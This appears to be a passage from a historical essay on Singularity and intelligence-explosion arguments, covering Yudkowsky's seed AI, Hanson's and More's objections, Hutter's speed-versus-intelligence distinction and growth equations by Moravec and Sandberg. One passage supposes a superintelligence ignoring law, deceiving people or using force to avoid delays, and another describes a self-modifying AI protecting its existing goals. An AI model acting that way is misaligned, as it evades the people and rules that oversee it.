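The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on add up to four years, the figure Yudkowsky had given the list. Hutter credits the idea, which is older than Yudkowsky's essay, to Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher who published a version in 1985.

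In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) restated the argument for chips that improve continuously. Let *t* be calendar time and *y* the total time that the researchers have experienced. If chip speed grows exponentially with *y*, then d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, because faster researchers experience more time in each calendar year. The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), where *C* is a constant. The speed is therefore 1/(*C* − *t*), which grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity at date *C*. With a doubling time of two years, the wait for infinite speed is 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years, rather than four years, because the researchers benefit from each small improvement without waiting for a complete doubling.

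The arithmetic is correct, so any objection must be to the premises. Leitl denied that computing power was doubling every two years, and complained that chips were hardly getting faster at fetching data from memory. Hanson replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and asked for "a bit more detailed argument" that it would double every two *subjective* years.

Past data cannot settle Hanson's question. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that human brains have always run at the same speed, so the record fits equally well whether chips improve with calendar time or with time as researchers experience it. He thought the second more plausible because better chips come from thinking and experiments, not from the passage of time alone. But the industry also kept hiring engineers during the past doublings, so the record does not show how much harder each doubling would have been for a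 team of fixed size.

This matters because the argument assumes that every doubling takes the same two years of subjective work. Suppose instead that each doubling takes more work than the one before:

| Extra work for each new doubling | Length of each interval compared with the last | Infinite speed arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 4 years |
| 20% | 60% | 5 years |
| 50% | 75% | 8 years |
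| 90% | 95% | 40 years |
| 100% | 100% | never |

The argument therefore still holds if each doubling takes considerably more work than the last. But if the work doubles each time, the researchers' extra speed only just offsets it, and chip speed keeps doubling every two years, as before.

Like Broderick's argument, this one depends on factories and experiments keeping pace with thought, but a silicon wafer spends weeks or months in a chip plant. Yudkowsky addresses this in his 2008 version by supposing that the researchers' robots and sensors speed up along with them, and that the customers and investors also run on the new chips. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) separate the process into three feedback loops: better software, better chip designs and more chip production. In their summary for the research group Forethought, they expect an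 explosion to start more gradually if it depends on the hardware loops than if software alone drives it.

In a September 1998 message preserved by Finney and colleagues, Hanson raised a historical difficulty. He wrote that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years although brain speed had not changed, while processors had become far faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney suggested that computers might still make up too little of the world's total thinking power to make a difference.

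Yudkowsky later answered by distinguishing researchers who *use* computers from researchers who *run* on them. He imagined giving engineers at the chip maker Intel computers from ten years in the future, and guessed that the time per doubling would fall from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen. If the engineers were uploads running on the chips, hardware from six doublings ahead would make them 64 times faster. The distinction explains why faster computers had done so little for progress, but it also means the record of human engineers using computers cannot confirm the argument.

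### A program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky turned to software partly because Max More doubted that human-level machines would quickly become superhuman. Yudkowsky tried to list everything that would affect whether they did, and realised that he needed a separate page. Its alternative titles included "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". Yudkowsky (1998) announced the page in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* on 7 September, describing it as half finished at 210 kilobytes.

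The page described a seed AI. As Yudkowsky defined the term in 2001, its builders only have to make a program that can improve its own source code, not a superintelligence. Each round of improvement then starts from the higher intelligence that the previous round produced.

A program can, at least in principle, read its own code, edit it, test the edited copy and go back to the old version if the new one fails. Nobody can do this with the wiring of their own neurons. Yudkowsky called code the machine's native sensory environment, and he wanted to give the seed AI a "codic cortex", a module that would perceive code as the visual cortex perceives shapes. In *What is a codic cortex?* (2000) he explained that this module would pick out simple features of a program, then larger patterns. It would not design anything, and it would leave the goals to other parts of the mind.

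In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called the combination of human thought and machine computation the "AI Advantage". He imagined Garry Kasparov merged with Deep Blue. This Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, pause for a fraction of a second while the machine examined a million moves, and continue thinking with the answer. A machine with every human ability would have the same advantage in programming, so Yudkowsky expected it to be well past human level from the start.

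Yudkowsky described the growth of a self-improving program with three quantities. *Power* is the computing hardware available, *efficiency* is how much intelligence the program gets out of that hardware, and *intelligence* is what lets it write more efficient code. The outcome depends on how much further improvement each gain makes possible. If a gain of 10 points leads to another of 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total gain levels off at 20 points. If each gain is 90 per cent as large as the last, the total is 100 points. If each is at least as large as the last, growth continues until something else limits it. Yudkowsky called the point where this open-ended growth begins the "Transcend Point".

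Most programs cannot keep improving themselves. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can sometimes optimise its own code. It then runs faster but does not get better at optimising, so a second pass gains nothing. EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that modified its own rules of thumb, got further but could not program itself for new subjects. Yudkowsky guessed that a seed AI would get stuck for the same reason until it understood its own architecture, and would then rise sharply past the human level, but he attached "no great force" to the idea that this would be the last obstacle.

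He also gave the best evidence against his own view, which is that all humans have roughly the same intelligence. This might mean that every mind gets stuck at about that level. He replied that genes and the growth of neurons wire the brain, and that this process does not improve when the resulting person is more intelligent, so the loop that a seed AI would use has never existed in people. This removes the evidence for a limit at human level, but it is not evidence that the loop would work.

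The theory also assumes, as was natural in 1998, that a machine's abilities lie in code that a good enough programmer can read. Today's leading AI systems get most of their abilities from training, which stores what they learn in billions of numbers. Such a system can rewrite the program that trains its successor, but it cannot learn how its own mind works by reading that program.

In the seed AI theory, a graph of chip speeds no longer gives the date of the Singularity, because someone first has to write the right program. Yudkowsky still thought hardware mattered a great deal. He thought the first seed AI might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain, or only a tenth. In the first case it would take off violently, since a program that became as efficient as a brain would free 99 per cent of its hardware for further growth. In the second it might stay at human level for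 years, though he thought no more than ten.

In June 1999 Yudkowsky worried that Microsoft's software no longer needed all the computing power that Intel could supply. He was designing a programming language to bring more demanding "scalable" programs into ordinary offices, so that Intel would keep selling the faster chips he needed. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed a whole AI industry, but in a note added after the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he conceded that this might be unnecessary.

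### Faster is not the same as smarter

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on mathematical definitions of intelligence, distinguishes two kinds of explosion that the 1996 argument conflated. A *speed explosion* is a rapid increase in computing resources, and an *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. To show the difference, he imagines a society of minds living in a virtual world.

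If the computers speed up the minds and their world together, the inhabitants become no cleverer and notice only that the universe outside seems to slow down. People outside see activity that becomes too fast to follow and eventually looks like random noise. Hutter doubts that they would still connect it with intelligence. They might see it as an interesting physical phenomenon instead.

If minds speed up but their surroundings do not, they have longer to think about each thing they observe and should make better decisions. Hutter suspects that this improvement has a limit, because even a very fast thinker can learn only so much from a small amount of information. Using the extra computing power to add more minds may help the society produce more inventions, but it does not make any individual more intelligent. Yudkowsky largely held this view by 2008. He wrote that a chimpanzee's brain is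 about a quarter the size of ours, but four years of its work do not add up to one year of a human's.

Hutter also asks whether intelligence can increase without limit. It cannot in noughts and crosses, because a perfect strategy exists. Chess has a perfect strategy too, though no practical computer could find it by searching every line of play to the end. Hutter's general measure of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, runs from zero to one.

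But an upper limit on intelligence is weak evidence against an explosion, because whether growth looks explosive depends on the scale. Suppose a chess program's intelligence *I* climbs steadily from 0 to a maximum of 1. Measured as 1/(1 − *I*), the same improvement goes to infinity. Chess ratings have the same problem. CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, published a graph in which the Elo ratings of chess programs rise in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, despite exponential growth in computing power. The graph is good evidence that exponential inputs need not produce an explosion in skill. However, every 100 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by about 1.8, so the odds grow exponentially when ratings rise in a straight line.

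Hutter doubts that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. We are more intelligent than dogs, not merely faster, and he sees no reason why evolution should have stopped close to that limit. Even a small lead in intelligence might matter enormously if the slightly better agent wins every contest.

Hutter disagrees with the seed AI theory on one important point. He thinks an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of hardware is implausible "even with algorithmic improvements", whereas Yudkowsky expected better code to carry the program past its Transcend Point before it improved any hardware. Hutter offers little argument for his view, and Yudkowsky had no measurements to support his.

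### Hanson asks for support

The same lack of measurements was a problem in the September 1998 debate. Hanson thought the history of AI suggested that progress comes from many small insights, which take years of reading and experience to accumulate, rather than from the few big breakthroughs that Yudkowsky's theory required. But he had organised the debate to discuss Vinge's concept, and on 11 September he told the list that he should probably stop answering Yudkowsky.

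Yudkowsky objected that Vinge's idea, though correct, was too abstract to test. He said people could argue about it only by analogy unless someone supplied "a specific model using challengeable assumptions". He listed six subjects on which facts could decide the matter: the progress of computing, the growth of seed AIs, the technology that superhumans might develop, brain enhancement, its effects on thought, and human society's reaction.

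Hanson answered that Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to represent what Vinge had meant. He also thought the analysis was so opaque that people would spend their time working out Yudkowsky's concept instead of Vinge's. If Vinge could not or would not defend his claims, Hanson would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported them.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was treating the Singularity as a concept in Vinge's mind, while he himself was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity", a real event that would or would not happen. If his model failed because, say, there were no large gains in intelligence to be made, that would probably count against every other version too.

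Yudkowsky was right that testing the idea requires specific assumptions, since nobody can refute a claim as vague as "big changes will come". But specific assumptions can still be false. His model depended most on how much each improvement in intelligence helps with the next, and neither the messages nor *Singularity Analysis* contained an estimate of this based on data.

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in 2008, in a series of blog posts that later became a book. Hanson called the model of uploaded engineers "extremely stark" and said it left out what even the simplest standard growth models include. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky was still discussing how to formalise the returns on reinvested intelligence, which he called an open problem.

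### Three schools

By then he had also distinguished his own version from similar ones. In "Three Major Singularity Schools", which his institute (now MIRI) published on its blog on 30 September (MIRI, 2007), he gave each school a moderate "core" claim and a more ambitious "strong" one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will change faster than the past did. | Progress follows smooth curves, from which we can date future inventions. |
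| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future beyond it is wholly unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can build still smarter minds. | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, which leads rapidly to superintelligence. |

MIRI describes the schools as "logically distinct". Their core claims support one another, but none implies the others. Technology could accelerate for centuries without producing a smarter mind, and smarter minds could be strange to us without being able to improve themselves quickly.

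The schools' strong claims tend to conflict. Extending Moore's Law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the event-horizon school, which says nobody can predict what happens after that point. It also assumes that progress will keep its human pace after machines take over the research, which the intelligence-explosion school denies.

Yudkowsky complained about people who mashed the schools into "Singularity paste", but his own "Staring into the Singularity" had done the same. It took a smooth curve from the first school and turned it into a runaway process like that of the third. In his announcement, he also promised to make clear the "utter incomprehensibility" of the minds at the end, the theme of the second school.

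He rejected the Inflexion Point of the Extropians' FAQ because it was only a definition. Calling the moment of fastest progress a Singularity gives no reason to expect that moment soon and doesn't explain what would follow from it.

### What Yudkowsky withdrew

Yudkowsky has since called everything he produced in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete. He has most clearly abandoned the speed argument. In 2008 he described Moore's Law as a "red herring" that was no use for predicting when AI would arrive, and his own scenario of researchers running on their chips as "not the tiniest bit realistic". He kept the equation only to show how strongly feedback can change a growth curve. He thought someone would start modifying the uploads to be more intelligent long before their speed approached infinity.

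He kept the idea of an intelligence explosion and was still defending its strong claim in 2007. But he has come to think that ordinary improvements by human programmers might produce a dangerous leap in ability before a machine improves itself.

Yudkowsky's most consequential reversal concerns what a superintelligence would want. In *Singularity Analysis* he argued that goals without a rational justification would not survive repeated self-improvement, because a smarter mind would notice that they had no basis and drop them. He gave an 85 per cent chance that there was a point beyond which rational goals were certain to prevail, at least in any seed AI that humans could design. He thought it only "very slightly plausible" that a superintelligence might keep arbitrary goals, and warned that trying to program them in would be incredibly dangerous. When another list member wrote that no group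 of humans could impose lasting constraints on a self-modifying mind, Yudkowsky (1998) answered, "Hallelujah, I finally found someone sane!"

Yudkowsky later argued almost the opposite and adopted the position that Bostrom had defended with his example of park benches. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. A machine that can predict the effects of its own modifications will likewise tend to protect the goals it already has, including bad ones. Its builders therefore have to get the goals right before it starts to improve itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky set out to design a machine with benevolent goals.

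## The Surge and the inflection point: acceleration without a break

Max More, whose doubts had helped to prompt Yudkowsky's seed AI theory, expected posthumans to arrive through a Surge and not in a single leap. He argues from how economies and organisations work. The movement's FAQ also describes a Singularity without a break, but bases this on the shape of a curve.

### The moment of fastest progress

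Krieger and colleagues explain accelerating progress as a loop between technology and population. Farming, for example, feeds more people, who have more ideas, so the next invention comes sooner. They expect progress to slow as engineers approach fundamental limits, such as the speed of light, so its rate must peak at some time. They call that time the Singularity because it comes once in human history, and they put its near edge at about 2035.

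An S-curve makes this definition precise. Suppose a technology can improve from 0 to 100, and its level *t* years after the midpoint is 100/(1 + e^(−*t*/10)).

| Years from the midpoint | Level | Points gained per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 9.8% |
| −20 | 11.9 | 1.05 | 8.8% |
| 0 | 50 | 2.5 | 5% |
| +20 | 88.1 | 1.05 | 1.2% |
| +40 | 98.2 | 0.18 | 0.2% |

The curve is steepest at the midpoint, but growth there is still finite, with the technology gaining about 2.5 points in its best year. Anyone who knew they were at the midpoint could also predict what comes after it, because the second half of the curve mirrors the first. In practice this would be hard to know, since the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential.

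When growth is "fastest" also depends on the measure. In the table, the percentage growth rate falls throughout, even while the yearly gain in points is rising. Similarly, the growth rate of world population peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, but the number of people added each year kept rising until about 1990. Both peaks were Singularities in the FAQ's sense, and ordinary life continued through them.

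The slowdown in population growth also weakens the loop. Anders Sandberg pointed out in the 1998 debate that parents have fewer children when they expect those children to survive and no longer depend on them in old age. Most models therefore showed the population levelling off at around 11 billion. Half of the FAQ's loop had begun to fail for social reasons, long before anyone came near a physical limit. To restart the loop, computers would have to replace people as the source of new ideas.

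Alexander Chislenko saw a pattern in these disappointments. Forecasters had plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. He thought people naturally pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, and that in the excitement "the whole history of the world looks like a preparation" for it. The FAQ's definition allows for a peak but does not specify which quantity to watch.

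### More's two objections

In his comment in the 1998 debate, More questioned whether superintelligence would follow quickly, almost automatically, from human-level AI, and whether it would then change everything within hours, days or at most a few weeks. He was sure, however, that machines would one day match humans.

More accepted that a human-level machine would soon run faster than a person, which is Vinge's weak superhumanity. But it would still have a limited imagination, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and have to wait for the results of experiments. Humans can match one fast thinker by dividing the work among many people. To go further, the machine would need fundamentally better ideas about intelligence. Cognitive scientists already have human-level minds and have not yet made anyone much smarter, so More saw no reason why machines of the same ability should do better. He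 thought that enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

Chislenko wrote that if we can model the intelligence of a small insect now, a million times more memory and speed will give us "a lot of very fast insects".

More's comparison with cognitive scientists is the weakest part of his case, because they cannot rewrite their own minds as a seed AI could. The later history of AI also counts somewhat against him. Since about 2012, researchers have made their systems more capable largely by training them with far more computing power and data. New designs helped too, but nobody had to work out a general theory of intelligence first. Even so, Yudkowsky called this "the best objection raised" in the debate, and repeatedly interrupted his answer to admit that More "could be right".

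More's doubts about the second assumption apply however superintelligence arises. Even if it appeared suddenly, he argued, it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. He thought the idea of an overnight transformation came more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist. He looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself but doubted that he could then change the world alone.

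Max More thought the speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. One or a few would make little difference to the economy. He thought superintelligence was most likely to come from a closer union of people and machines, in which case it could spread quickly. A lone superintelligence would then face billions of augmented humans, and corporations using future versions of 1990s supply-chain software. He made one exception to his forecast of slow physical change, which might not hold if advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before superintelligence.

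His main evidence was the computer. Businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity seemed to improve only in the few years before the debate, after companies reorganised their work around them. The economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. After 1995, American productivity growth roughly doubled for about a decade.

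This is good evidence that a useful machine can exist for a long time before it changes the economy. It is weaker evidence about human-level AI, because a machine with human abilities could do some of the work of reorganising an office, which a computer in 1970 could not. More wrote that, in case he was wrong, he would tighten his seatbelt, keep taking the smart drugs and treat all computers with the greatest respect.

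### Benford's resistive term

Gregory Benford made a similar objection in the language of physics. He wrote that "a simple resistive term" can remove any singularity, and that such a term always exists. He meant that nothing works perfectly. Power supplies fail, machines develop faults, and anyone who pulls ahead still depends on other people for physical necessities.

Suppose progress *x* starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *x*² per century. Then *x* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite after 100 years. If weak friction reduces the growth rate by *x*³/100, growth stops as *x* approaches 100 and the infinity disappears, as Benford said it would. But *x* takes about 92 years to climb from 1 to 10 and only 16 more to reach 99. People living through those 16 years would probably still call it a Singularity. More's Surge therefore requires friction that is strong and takes effect early.

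Benford expected some of the resistance to come from an "outraged humanity", because "envy is eternal". But he also expected most people barely to notice that anyone had pulled ahead, so it is hard to see why they would be outraged. Yudkowsky's biblical parody, in the collection by Finney and colleagues, has a verse on this kind of argument. In it, science-fiction authors who have watched the government ruin the space programme conclude that the superintelligent will be "laid low by lack of infrastructure".

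### Copies and assemblers

The most serious difficulty for More's claim that a superintelligence would need slower colleagues is that a program can be copied. If a company ran a million copies of a capable researcher at 100 times human speed, they would do 100 million years of thinking each year, about ten times as much as all the world's researchers. The copies could specialise, check one another's work and write software without consulting a human.

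More had considered millions of fast minds working together and predicted "impressively swift improvements, but not a radical discontinuity". Hal Finney was less sure. In a message preserved by Finney and colleagues, he suggested that machines might gain thousands, then millions, then billions of times humanity's total computing power, and that problem-solving ability could grow by a similar factor. Robin Hanson answered that at current rates computing power would double only about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. An economy that doubled at that rate would still grow several times faster than any in history, which fits More's description of a Surge rather well.

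The copies would also have to act on the physical world. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to use nanotechnology as "rapid infrastructure", building whatever it needed with assemblers instead of waiting for human factories. Nick Bostrom also expected superintelligence to lead quickly to nanotechnology, but he did not think nanotechnology alone would produce a Singularity. Designing complex machines and medical instruments would still be a huge task, and he expected it to take several years before assemblers made most products.

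In September 1998 Yudkowsky told the list that the Singularity would come between an hour and a year after a machine with transhuman technological ability. He admitted that he had only an amateur's grasp of the technologies that would make this possible. He relied on Drexler's assurance that they would work, though nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler, and he would reassure Drexler if Drexler worried about the programming. He knew of nobody who understood all the relevant fields well enough to work out the combined effect, so his estimate depended on several experts each being right about their own subject and on the parts fitting together.

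### The delays that remain

If the copies are as capable as the argument assumes, they would largely remove the need for human colleagues. They could also earn money by selling software or research, though someone would first have to buy the computers. Once the first assemblers worked, they would remove much of the delay in construction. Until then, even a superintelligence would have to use existing laboratories and suppliers.

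Experiments are harder to avoid. A million researchers can choose better experiments and run many at once, but they cannot make a mouse age faster or shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years. Vinge answered More with his earlier point about faster simulations, and Finney added that the simulations could be larger and more realistic. Simulation replaces experiments where scientists already know the rules, as with the airflow over a wing. It helps less with a new drug, whose side effects may depend on biology that nobody has yet measured.

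Suppose a project takes ten years, with eight spent on thinking and meetings and two on waiting for experiments and construction. Even infinitely fast minds would need two years to finish it. That fivefold speedup would be astonishing across a whole economy, but still finite.

Neither copies nor assemblers would make a regulator approve a product or a company change its habits. A superintelligence could avoid some of this delay by starting new companies, which have no old habits to change. It could also ignore the law, deceive people or use force. More assumes that it would seek cooperation, as a business does. This assumption about its goals matters as much as his economics, because a machine that did not care about permission would face fewer of the delays he predicts.

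### Whether everyone moves together

Uneven progress creates another problem. Finney worried about "social shear", in which some people push forward as fast as they can, others hang back, and still others try to hold society together. Hanson replied that society had always had more ideas than it could put into practice, and that the rate at which it absorbs change had long limited growth.

Sandberg devoted his comment in the 1998 debate to whether technology spreads fast enough to stop groups from drifting ever further apart. Suppose a leading country's technology becomes twice as good every ten years, and other countries copy each advance after ten years. The leader's technology is then always twice as good as theirs. If the doubling time falls to one year while copying still takes ten, the leader's technology becomes 1,024 times as good. The gap stays the same only if copying speeds up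 as much as invention does.

Sandberg found some forces widening the gap between advanced groups and others, and some narrowing it. Scientists in poor countries often could not afford the journals they needed, which made it harder for them to publish and be cited. But research was moving onto the internet, and trade gives advanced groups a reason to teach others, who then become better customers and partners. He also observed that technologies were spreading faster. In the 1980s Swedes had called the mobile phone a *yuppie-nalle*, or yuppie's teddy bear, because mostly rich people owned one. By 1998 a sizeable share of the population had one, and it no longer showed status.

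He also doubted that a small group could race ahead in everything. Advanced projects need specialists from many fields, so a group has to reach a certain size before it can keep developing on its own. He guessed that this minimum lies between a small nation and the entire world economy. He added that the United States had been unable to stop other countries from developing nuclear weapons.

The minimum size is a strong safeguard if the specialists are people, who take decades to train, but a much weaker one if they are programs. A company that could copy an expert in every field might match the expertise of Sandberg's small nation with a single data centre. Copying therefore threatens both his argument and More's, and may be the greater threat to his, because a company can get far ahead of its competitors without changing the whole world quickly.

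### More's view since 1998

In 1998 More wrote that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, debated three meanings of "Singularity", and More now accepted the Surge as a Singularity "of the third kind". He still expected no sudden break. He thought people might become posthuman in stages and at different times, and would probably achieve very long lives before superintelligence.

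Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts technology by extending exponential trends, replied that people were also adopting inventions faster, citing a chart of how long it took a quarter of Americans to start using each one. But acquiring a technology is easier than reorganising around it. More, who advised businesses, had seen many projects to install customer-management software fail even though the software worked, because the companies had not changed their procedures or their employees' incentives.

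More also mentioned fuel cells, which engineers had invented long before but which "only now" seemed ready to make a major contribution to the energy supply. Kurzweil agreed that their use was about to grow rapidly. Over twenty years later, fuel cells still supply only a tiny share of the world's energy. The wait has been longer than More expected, which strengthens his point about delay.

He did expect human psychology and culture to hold progress back until people could understand and adjust their own minds. Kurzweil's formulas might therefore predict too much progress early on and too little near the end. In that case, More's Surge would be flatter than Kurzweil's curve for decades and then steeper, which is closer to the sudden change he had argued against.

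A decade later he was more cautious about whether the acceleration would last. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes him as finding the Singularity "a little bit too 'singular'", because it assumes that all technologies will take off together. He expected a surge, or perhaps a series of surges, that might slow down or trail off. American productivity fits this description, since its growth sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed again after about a decade.

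In 2025 More returned to the subject in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August. A reader of the August essay doubted that technological change was accelerating at all. American productivity, he wrote, had grown by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020. That is a fall from about 2.1 to 1.7 per cent a year. He claimed that in any two consecutive periods of equal length since 1950, growth was faster in the earlier one. This is wrong for the decades before and after 1995, because productivity grew faster in the later decade as companies learned to use their computers.

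The reply, apparently by More, accepted that economic growth had not sped up. Growth might speed up with AI, he wrote, "but so far we have seen no sign". He added that many believers in the Singularity expect a break in the trend rather than a smooth exponential, so decades of slow growth do not refute their view.

The reader's figures end in 2020, before AI systems that could write and program were widely used, so they cannot measure the effect of those systems. More's example of the computer would lead us to expect a delay of several years after that. Such a delay is also compatible with Yudkowsky's theory, in which little need happen before a machine reaches the Transcend Point. The two views differ about what happens once machines can do most research without human help. More's frictions imply that the economy would then grow faster for years or decades, while Yudkowsky's 1998 estimate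 allows at most one year.

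## Whether progress speeds itself up enough for a Singularity

More and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the great change will take decades or less than a year, but both expect better technology to bring the next improvement sooner. Nearly every version of the Singularity starts from that expectation. Whether a Singularity follows depends on how strong the feedback is. A savings account also grows faster as its balance rises, but the balance never becomes infinite in a finite time.

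### What the versions take for granted

Four assumptions recur in these arguments, though few versions need all of them:

- Progress feeds on itself, because new tools and knowledge help people to find more.
- Computing power is a fair measure of progress in general, or at least of progress in AI.
- Whenever one technology nears its limits, another replaces it, as in Broderick's stack of S-curves.
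- Minds can run on machines.

The link between computing power and AI is much better supported than the link between computing power and progress in general. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI programs tend to improve as fast as their researchers get access to better hardware. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, estimated that over the last few centuries population had doubled about every 70 years, consumption per person every 35 and scientific progress every 15, while computing power had doubled every two years for half a century. At those rates, computing power grows more than 30 million times over in fifty years, while consumption per person grows less than threefold.

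The economist Arnold Kling (2008) denied that a machine could run a mind by emulating a brain. He argued that a brain depends on everything its body has experienced, so an emulator that had not lived in his body while he learned to catch a baseball could not direct that body to catch one. A reader replied that an exact copy would include whatever the learning had left behind in the brain. This answers the baseball example if a scan can capture those traces, which nobody has yet shown for a human brain. Kling's objection also does not apply to other kinds of AI, since a machine can do research without being a copy of anyone.

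### Two kinds of feedback

Let *x* be the level of technology and *k* a constant. If technology grows at a rate proportional to its level, then d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, and growth is exponential: *x* = *x*₀e^(*kt*), where *x*₀ is the level at the start. The percentage growth rate never changes, and *x* is finite on every date.

Suppose that better technology also raises the percentage growth rate, so that doubling *x* doubles the rate. Then d*x*/d*t* = *kx*². Dividing by *x*² and integrating gives 1/*x* = 1/*x*₀ − *kt*. The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*k*·*x*₀), where *x* becomes infinite.

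With *k* = 0.02 and *x*₀ = 1, both curves start by growing at 2 per cent a year:

| Year | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 37.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 43.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite |

The exponential curve doubles every 35 years. The hyperbolic curve takes 25 years to double, then 12.5, then 6.25, and reaches infinity in year 50. After ten years the two differ by about 2 per cent, which is less than the error in most historical estimates, so someone with only the first decade of data could not tell which curve they were on.

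### Moravec's equations

Hans Moravec, the roboticist, wanted to know what kind of link between knowledge and computers would produce the second curve. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, started with the generous assumption that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a fixed factor. If *W* is the world's knowledge and *V* is computer speed, *V* = e^*W*. He then tried three kinds of research force:

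1. A constant number of people work without help and add knowledge at a steady rate. Computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's Law.
2. Computers do all the research and add knowledge in proportion to their speed. Speed then follows 1/(*T* − *t*) and becomes infinite at date *T*.
3. People keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. Speed follows Moore's Law for a long time, bends upwards and again becomes infinite.

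Moravec thought the mixed case was the most realistic. It also makes the question hardest to settle from past data, because its curve starts as an ordinary exponential. Believers and sceptics would therefore both expect to see decades of steady progress.

Moravec soon decided that *V* = e^*W*, in which computing speed rises exponentially with knowledge, was too optimistic. It holds for independent inventions, whose gains multiply. For example, a sorting method that halves the work in a calculation and a circuit that fits twice as many components into the same space together give a fourfold gain. But much new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through more knowledge takes more computing power, so he considered weaker relationships. Growth is only exponential if speed rises in proportion to knowledge, but speed still becomes infinite at a finite date if it rises with the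 square of knowledge, because both the power of each computer and the number of computers grow with knowledge.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced this with a simpler result. If technology grows at a rate proportional to some power of its own level, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*^*p*, any power above 1 leads to an infinite value on a finite date. That date gets later as the power approaches 1. With the starting values used above, it is 50 years away for a power of 2, 100 years for 1.5, 500 years for 1.1 and 5,000 years for 1.01.

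Moravec also found growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. If d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 + log *x*), the exponent itself grows exponentially. Starting from *x* = 1, plain exponential growth (d*x*/d*t* = *x*) reaches 148 after five time units. Growth with a power of 1.01 (d*x*/d*t* = *x*^1.01) reaches only 169 by then, although it becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec's double exponential reaches about 10^64. Whether a formula goes to infinity is therefore a poor guide to how soon anything dramatic happens. Most extropian versions of the Singularity need very fast growth within a human lifetime, not infinite growth.

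### What the growth models have in common

Sandberg collected more than a dozen models of this sort in his 2009 survey. One, taken from a sketch by Yudkowsky, needs no acceleration. Machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low level, and nobody pays much attention because people barely notice differences between unintelligent machines. When it then passes through the narrow range of human abilities, its steady progress looks like a sudden leap.

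Most of the other models depend on a power like Moravec's. Economists who model knowledge as helping to produce more knowledge have usually chosen equations that keep it finite. Sandberg quotes one pair who required that knowledge never become infinite and never have been zero, and who concluded that it must grow exponentially. He objects that a model can be useful for the next fifty years without holding forever. Newton's theory of gravity also produces infinities in extreme cases, and engineers still rely on it. If a growth model reaches infinity at some date, something the model leaves out must take over by then. Exponential growth also requires a power of exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

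In models with several inputs, growth can run away even when each input alone has diminishing returns. For example, with a fixed number of people, past inventions and accumulated equipment can together produce runaway growth that neither could produce alone.

Ray Solomonoff, whose 1985 paper anticipated Yudkowsky's idea of reaching infinity in four years, modelled a community of computer scientists that can buy artificial colleagues. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first, and faster as the community grows. If the community's yearly budget is at first enough to buy the equivalent of its original members, the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes about 21. The result depends far less on money than on the assumption that progress always speeds up in proportion to the number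 of researchers.

Larger cities produce more wealth and more inventions per person, so in one model their growth should accelerate towards infinity. But a city would run short of resources first and then collapse, unless some innovation reset the limits in time. Each reset delays collapse for less time than the one before, so the innovations must come faster and faster, like the successive replacements in Broderick's S-curves.

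Sandberg concludes that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. He is not surprised that so many models show such growth, because equations with this kind of feedback behave that way. The important question is whether the real world has such returns. Historical data can bear on versions of the Singularity in which the acceleration is already under way, but he warns that it can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion, which would begin with a kind of machine that has never existed.

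### The population that was to become infinite

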